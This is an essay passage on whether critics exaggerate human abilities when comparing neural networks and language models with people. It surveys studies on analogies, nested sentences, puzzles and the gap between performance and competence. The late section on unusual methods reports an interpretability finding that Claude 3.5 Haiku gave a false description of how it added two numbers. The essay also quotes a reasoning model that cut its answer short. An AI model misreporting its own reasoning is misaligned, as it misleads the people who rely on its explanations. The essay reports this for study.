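Buckner concludes that unbiased assessments "would score humans similarly to DNNs along all four criteria". The Go figures alone make that doubtful. Even where it is true, two systems can have the same fault for different reasons, as when a tired student and a calculator with a failing battery both get a sum wrong. This second objection doesn't undermine his stated aim, which is only to show that the four criticisms don't establish a fundamental difference between humans and DNNs. But it does count against his title's comparison of DNNs to mirrors, since a mirror shows us our own blemishes rather than similar ones.

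Bowers and colleagues pressed this point in a 2023 article on severe testing. As Mayo explains the idea, a result supports a claim only if the test could have exposed the claim as false. Bowers and colleagues argue that most evidence for similarities between networks and human vision does not meet this requirement, because researchers look for agreement and rarely try to disprove it.

One experiment used objects made of parts, where the right category depended on how the parts were arranged. People and networks both learned from labelled examples, and at first the networks seemed to do just as well as people. The experimenters then swapped the positions of the parts, so that what had been above was now below. People changed their answers, but the networks didn't. The networks had apparently relied on which parts were present, which was enough to do well in training, while people had learned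 how the parts were arranged.

Bowers gives another example in his comment on the post. Centaur, a model of human behaviour published in *Nature*, predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. But Bowers and his co-authors found that it could often recall 256 digits in a short-term memory test where people manage about seven, and could respond accurately with a reaction time of one millisecond. *Nature* declined to publish their criticism, arguing partly that nobody should expect the model to match people in extreme situations.

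This test does not inflate human abilities, because it uses the ordinary human limit as the standard, as Hume's Dictum requires. Centaur fails as a model of human memory because it remembers too much. Critics can therefore argue that networks are unlike us without exaggerating what people can do. Bowers and his colleagues are not hostile to networks in general, and they agreed in a reply to commentators that networks will play an important role in modelling human vision.

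### What the book adds

Buckner returned to these questions in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). The opening chapter partly answers the objection about shared processes. He calls current networks "at best, slivers of rational agents" and doesn't assume that they are intelligent. He says it would be confused to give AlphaGo a medal, because it doesn't care whether it wins. He also takes up the philosopher Catherine Stinson's argument that matching behaviour cannot justify conclusions about the human mind, since two systems may get the same result in different ways. To support such conclusions, the systems would have to share some abstract kind of mechanism. Buckner acknowledges that the models needed to link networks to minds in this way are still largely unknown.

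In the chapter, Buckner also accuses nativists, who believe that a human-like mind needs a good deal of specialised innate knowledge, of anthropofabulation. He complains that several of them write as though the evidence for such knowledge in infants were almost beyond dispute, even though some of the best-known infant experiments have failed to replicate. He attributes this to an overly rosy view of human thought, or of how well science understands what makes it unique. The second explanation stretches the term, because a researcher who trusts a few infant studies too much has misjudged the evidence but hasn't necessarily exaggerated what people can do.

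Reviewers have been more critical of the book's positive theory that several general-purpose learning systems working together can account for human thought. Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, praise the book's discussion of how sceptics exaggerate human performance but find the theory too loosely stated to yield testable predictions.

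The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf concentrated on compositionality, which the 2021 article had set aside. In *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), his comments from a 2024 panel on the book, he cited a study in which people judged 1,350 images by the image generator DALL-E 2 to match their descriptions only 22% of the time on average. In another study, people answered questions about multi-panel images perfectly, while the best model reached about 72%. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores shouldn't be used to judge current ones. But the second study measured human performance instead of assuming it, so an inflated view of people can't explain the gap.

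Weiskopf anticipated that defenders of networks would answer by changing the training data until the models passed. He pointed out that this may break a rule Buckner's own project depends on. A network can show how people learn from experience only if its training plausibly matches the experience people have.

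## Disputes over what language models understand

Buckner left language out of his 2021 article, but the argument he described is now common in disputes about language models. A critic points to a task that a model fails and concludes that the model doesn't understand what it reads or writes. Others reply by asking how people would do on the same task under the same conditions. If most people would fail too, the critic has set the standard too high. If they would pass, the model may lack the ability, or something else about the test may have caused the failure.

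*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, by the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026), gives the most detailed account of that last possibility. It relies on the distinction Noam Chomsky drew in linguistics in 1965 between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence is what the system can do under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a student who panics in the exam performs badly despite having it. According to Millière and Rathkopf, AI researchers readily suspect that a model's success is like the cheat's, but rarely ask whether its failure is like the panicking student's.

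### Three ways to fail despite competence

An auxiliary factor is something other than the ability being tested that makes a subject fail the test. Millière and Rathkopf describe three that affect language models.

A model can do poorly on a test because the task demands an extra skill. Hu and Frank (2024) asked models which was the better English sentence, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and told them to answer with a number. They also checked which sentence the models treated as more probable, without asking a question. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did, because answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following its rules.

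Another is a limit on computation during the test. A model that has to answer at once may get a problem wrong that it solves when it can write out intermediate steps, much as a student may need pen and paper. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone putting glow sticks in jars who had to get larger jars because the "blank" were too big. After a few rounds of processing the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks".

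The last is interference between mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues (2022) studied small networks learning modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A network could learn a general method and still do badly on new problems because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its scores rose once further training had removed those memorised answers.

A defender could use these distinctions to excuse almost any failure by supposing that better conditions would have revealed a hidden competence. The three examples are convincing because performance improved once the suspected obstacle was gone, but that doesn't always happen. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recalls a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, whom researchers raised with sign language in case chimpanzees couldn't talk only because they had the wrong vocal tract. Nim learned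 some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case for a real difference in competence.

### Nested sentences

In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could match verbs to subjects when one clause sits inside another. In "The keys that the man holds are", the verb "holds" goes with "man" and "are" goes with "keys". A longer version puts three words between "man" and "holds", as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". For each verb, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave the right and wrong forms. Their English models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa.

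On the short sentences, the models made very few errors with the inner verb. With the three extra words, they fell below chance, though only for certain combinations of nouns. The GPT-2 models failed when the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are". People in an earlier experiment also found the inner verb hard but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grasp of syntax was brittle compared with ours.

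Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He tested two versions of the model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and put either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports that with two examples the smaller model did at least as well as people and beat them on the more complex sentences, and that the larger one beat people on almost everything. Two examples still gave the models less information than the people had received.

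This is probably the defenders' best case, because Lampinen made the conditions more equal and compared the models with measured human scores. GPT-2, a smaller and older model, may still have lacked the ability, but Lampinen's result undermines any general conclusion about networks of this type. It also exposes a double standard, since linguists usually attribute people's trouble with deeply nested sentences to limited memory, and few conclude that English speakers don't know English grammar. Firestone uses one such sentence to explain what competence is.

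Drawing on work by Oh and Linzen, Lappin also argues that models may beat people at this task largely through better memory. A language model has access to everything in its prompt, whereas a person has to hold the start of a sentence in mind while reading the rest. A higher score therefore doesn't show that models process sentences as we do.

### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

The dispute over analogies has been harder to settle. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of their analogy problems. Some of the problems used strings of letters. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people say "i j k m".

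GPT-3 might have picked up such patterns from its training text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore invented alphabets with some letters swapped or with symbols in place of letters. If "b" and "u" swap places, "a b c d" becomes "a u c d". They gave these problems to three GPT models and about 260 people. They also took some puzzles in which the solver fills a gap in a grid of digits and moved the gap from its usual place at the bottom right.

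| Average accuracy | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| Letter strings, hardest | 26.0% | 19.5% |
| Digit grids, gap in usual place | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digit grids, gap moved | 77.1% | 47.7% |

People don't find all of these puzzles easy, and they failed the hardest letter-string problems nearly three times in four. But on the simplest problems, people did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the normal one, whereas the models did worse with the strange ones.

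Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, blamed an auxiliary factor. They argued that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to work out each letter's position, and language models were known to be bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up positions and got 70 of 120 problems right, which was not significantly different from people's performance. Nearly half of its errors followed a valid but less abstract rule, as did 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

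Lewis and Mitchell answered that a person can see that one letter follows another without knowing that "b" is the sixth letter. Millière and Rathkopf are more sympathetic to the counting defence. They note that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take through the alphabet, but can glance back at it as they count.

On the simplest problems, Lewis and Mitchell seem to have the better argument. When they checked whether the models could name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, GPT-4 was right every time. So it had the information it needed but often failed to recognize that this relation was the relevant one, and recognizing the relevant relation is a large part of making an analogy. Difficulty counting letters doesn't explain the digit grid results either. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions they checked, yet its accuracy fell by 33 percentage points when the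 gap moved, while people's did not fall. Some other auxiliary factor might explain the drop, but someone would still have to identify it.

These GPT models are now old, so their scores are little evidence of how current models would perform. They do show that a sceptic can argue for doubt that language models understand without overstating human abilities.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a more dramatic failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave four puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of steps before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need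 1,023. As the puzzles grew, every model's accuracy eventually fell to near zero. Close to that point, the models also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room for longer ones.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, made several objections:

- **Length.** A full list of moves for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens (the small units of text that models produce), and the models' limit was 64,000.
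- **Impossible puzzles.** Some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution, but the models still got zero for not solving them.
- **Format.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well, though he ran only a few trials.

The objection that some puzzles were impossible is decisive for those puzzles. The objection about length is weaker, because most models failed before reaching nine disks, and a full answer for nine disks needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

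All three objections concern the design of the test, and none depends on what people can do. One could also reply that people might fail the test too. Someone who gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves without an error only about 36% of the time, and most people are probably less careful. But this is a guess until someone gives people the same puzzles under the same rules, including whether they may use real disks or correct a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues were mainly comparing models with and without extended reasoning.

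The two sides also had different abilities in mind. Writing the program shows that a model has the procedure for solving the puzzle, which is a common programming exercise. Carrying out that procedure over hundreds of moves is a separate skill that the Apple researchers cared about.

The Apple paper does report human scores elsewhere, where they support the sceptics. People did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, which suggests that the 2025 edition was easier. The models did worse on it, possibly because their training data included the older questions.

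### Unusual methods and false self-reports

Millière and Rathkopf also describe mechanistic chauvinism, a bias that applies when a model succeeds at something rather than fails. It is the assumption that a model lacks real competence because its method differs from the human one. In their example, a model that adds by looking up memorised sums isn't competent, because it can't handle new ones, but a model with a general method for addition is competent even if no person adds that way.

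In a footnote, Millière and Rathkopf compare mechanistic chauvinism to anthropofabulation. Both can lead to standards that no non-human could meet. Mechanistic chauvinism concerns how a system gets its answer, while anthropofabulation concerns how we define a mental term and how well we think people perform, so a critic could know exactly how badly people do arithmetic and still be a mechanistic chauvinist.

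The argument is common in work on language models from 2025 and 2026, but hardly any of it seems to use Buckner's word, anthropofabulation. The footnote is one of the few exceptions.

In 2025, Anthropic published research tracing how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the answer and the other works out its last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

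If the method also works on other sums, rejecting this one because the model used two paths would be mechanistic chauvinism. The model's false description of its method doesn't show that it can't add, since people also give false accounts of their own reasoning, as they did in the choice-blindness experiments. But because the description was false, nobody should trust the model's explanation as a record of what it did. Believing the explanation because it sounds like a person's is the opposite mistake, anthropomorphism.

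### What the sceptics get right

Fluent text makes that mistake tempting. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Lewis's co-author, discusses the mistake in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference talk. She compares language models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that the horse could answer only when it could see the face of a questioner who knew the answer.

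Mitchell proposes six principles for testing machines. Researchers should watch for their own anthropomorphism, run controls for other explanations, vary the test items, examine how the system gets its answers, separate performance from competence, and study errors and negative results. Most of these guard against giving a model too much credit, but separating performance from competence also guards against giving it too little. Mitchell also wants researchers to apply the same scepticism to claims about human infants. A well-known 2007 study found that babies prefer helpful puppets to unhelpful ones, but a 2024 replication across 37 laboratories found no such preference.

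Mitchell's group gave models and people visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid, and also asked them to state the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this difference. But some of the models' unintended rules fit the examples and used the numbers that stood for colours in the models' version of the task. Counting those rules against the models comes close to mechanistic chauvinism, unless the rules also fail on new puzzles.

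Equal scores can also conceal larger differences. Lappin describes a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 scored 76.8% on diagnostic quizzes with brain scans, better than two of three medical experts. Its score without the scans was also 76.8%. The written descriptions of symptoms had apparently been enough, so the quiz was a poor test of whether the model could read a scan. (A fair comparison would need the experts' scores without the scans as well.)

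The linguist Emily Bender has a more basic objection. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from the form of text has no way to learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, and starts answering them itself. It can keep up small talk, but when one islander asks for help fending off a bear with sticks, it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, go further and deny that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture.

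The charge of anthropofabulation has little force against Bender, because the octopus argument depends on people learning words partly by dealing with the things the words refer to. It doesn't require people to be especially clever. The argument is more vulnerable in its prediction that the octopus will be useless in unfamiliar situations. If a model gives good advice about such situations, Bender can still say that it doesn't understand the advice, but then has to explain what difference the missing understanding makes. Otherwise "understanding" becomes an honorific, like the "real" and "genuine" that Buckner warned about.

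Both sides need human scores, but they don't always have them. Lappin judges that models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. Part of the evidence is a study of planning problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of points, in which the models' accuracy fell quickly as the problems grew. As Lappin acknowledges, nobody tested people on those problems, so the results can't support a comparison.

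Defenders of language models can err in the other direction by answering every failure with "people do that too". In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) coined the title word for the biased belief that human thought works like a language model. A shared error doesn't show that it does, just as a shared error didn't show that the tired student worked like the calculator.

### When models outperform people

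Models now prove theorems that nearly all people could not. This settles much of the dispute about performance in mathematics, because the models meet any standard based on an accurate account of what ordinary people can do. A critic who still denies that the models reason must point to how they find the proofs, which risks mechanistic chauvinism, or to how unreliable they are elsewhere.

Unreliability is the better argument, because researchers can measure it in both people and machines. In another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It was right 86% of the time, against 78% for people. But it got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first and only 13 when it came second, while the order made no difference to people. More recently, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two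 small models on letter strings in the normal alphabet. With two worked examples, both could usually move the last letter forward by one. When the task was to move the first letter back by one, one of the models got that letter right only 23.6% of the time.

People's abilities are also uneven, and a brilliant mathematician may be a poor judge of character. But we know from long experience which human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can continue the alphabet forwards can nearly always work out which letter comes before "d", so we rarely check. With a language model, we have to test the two abilities separately.
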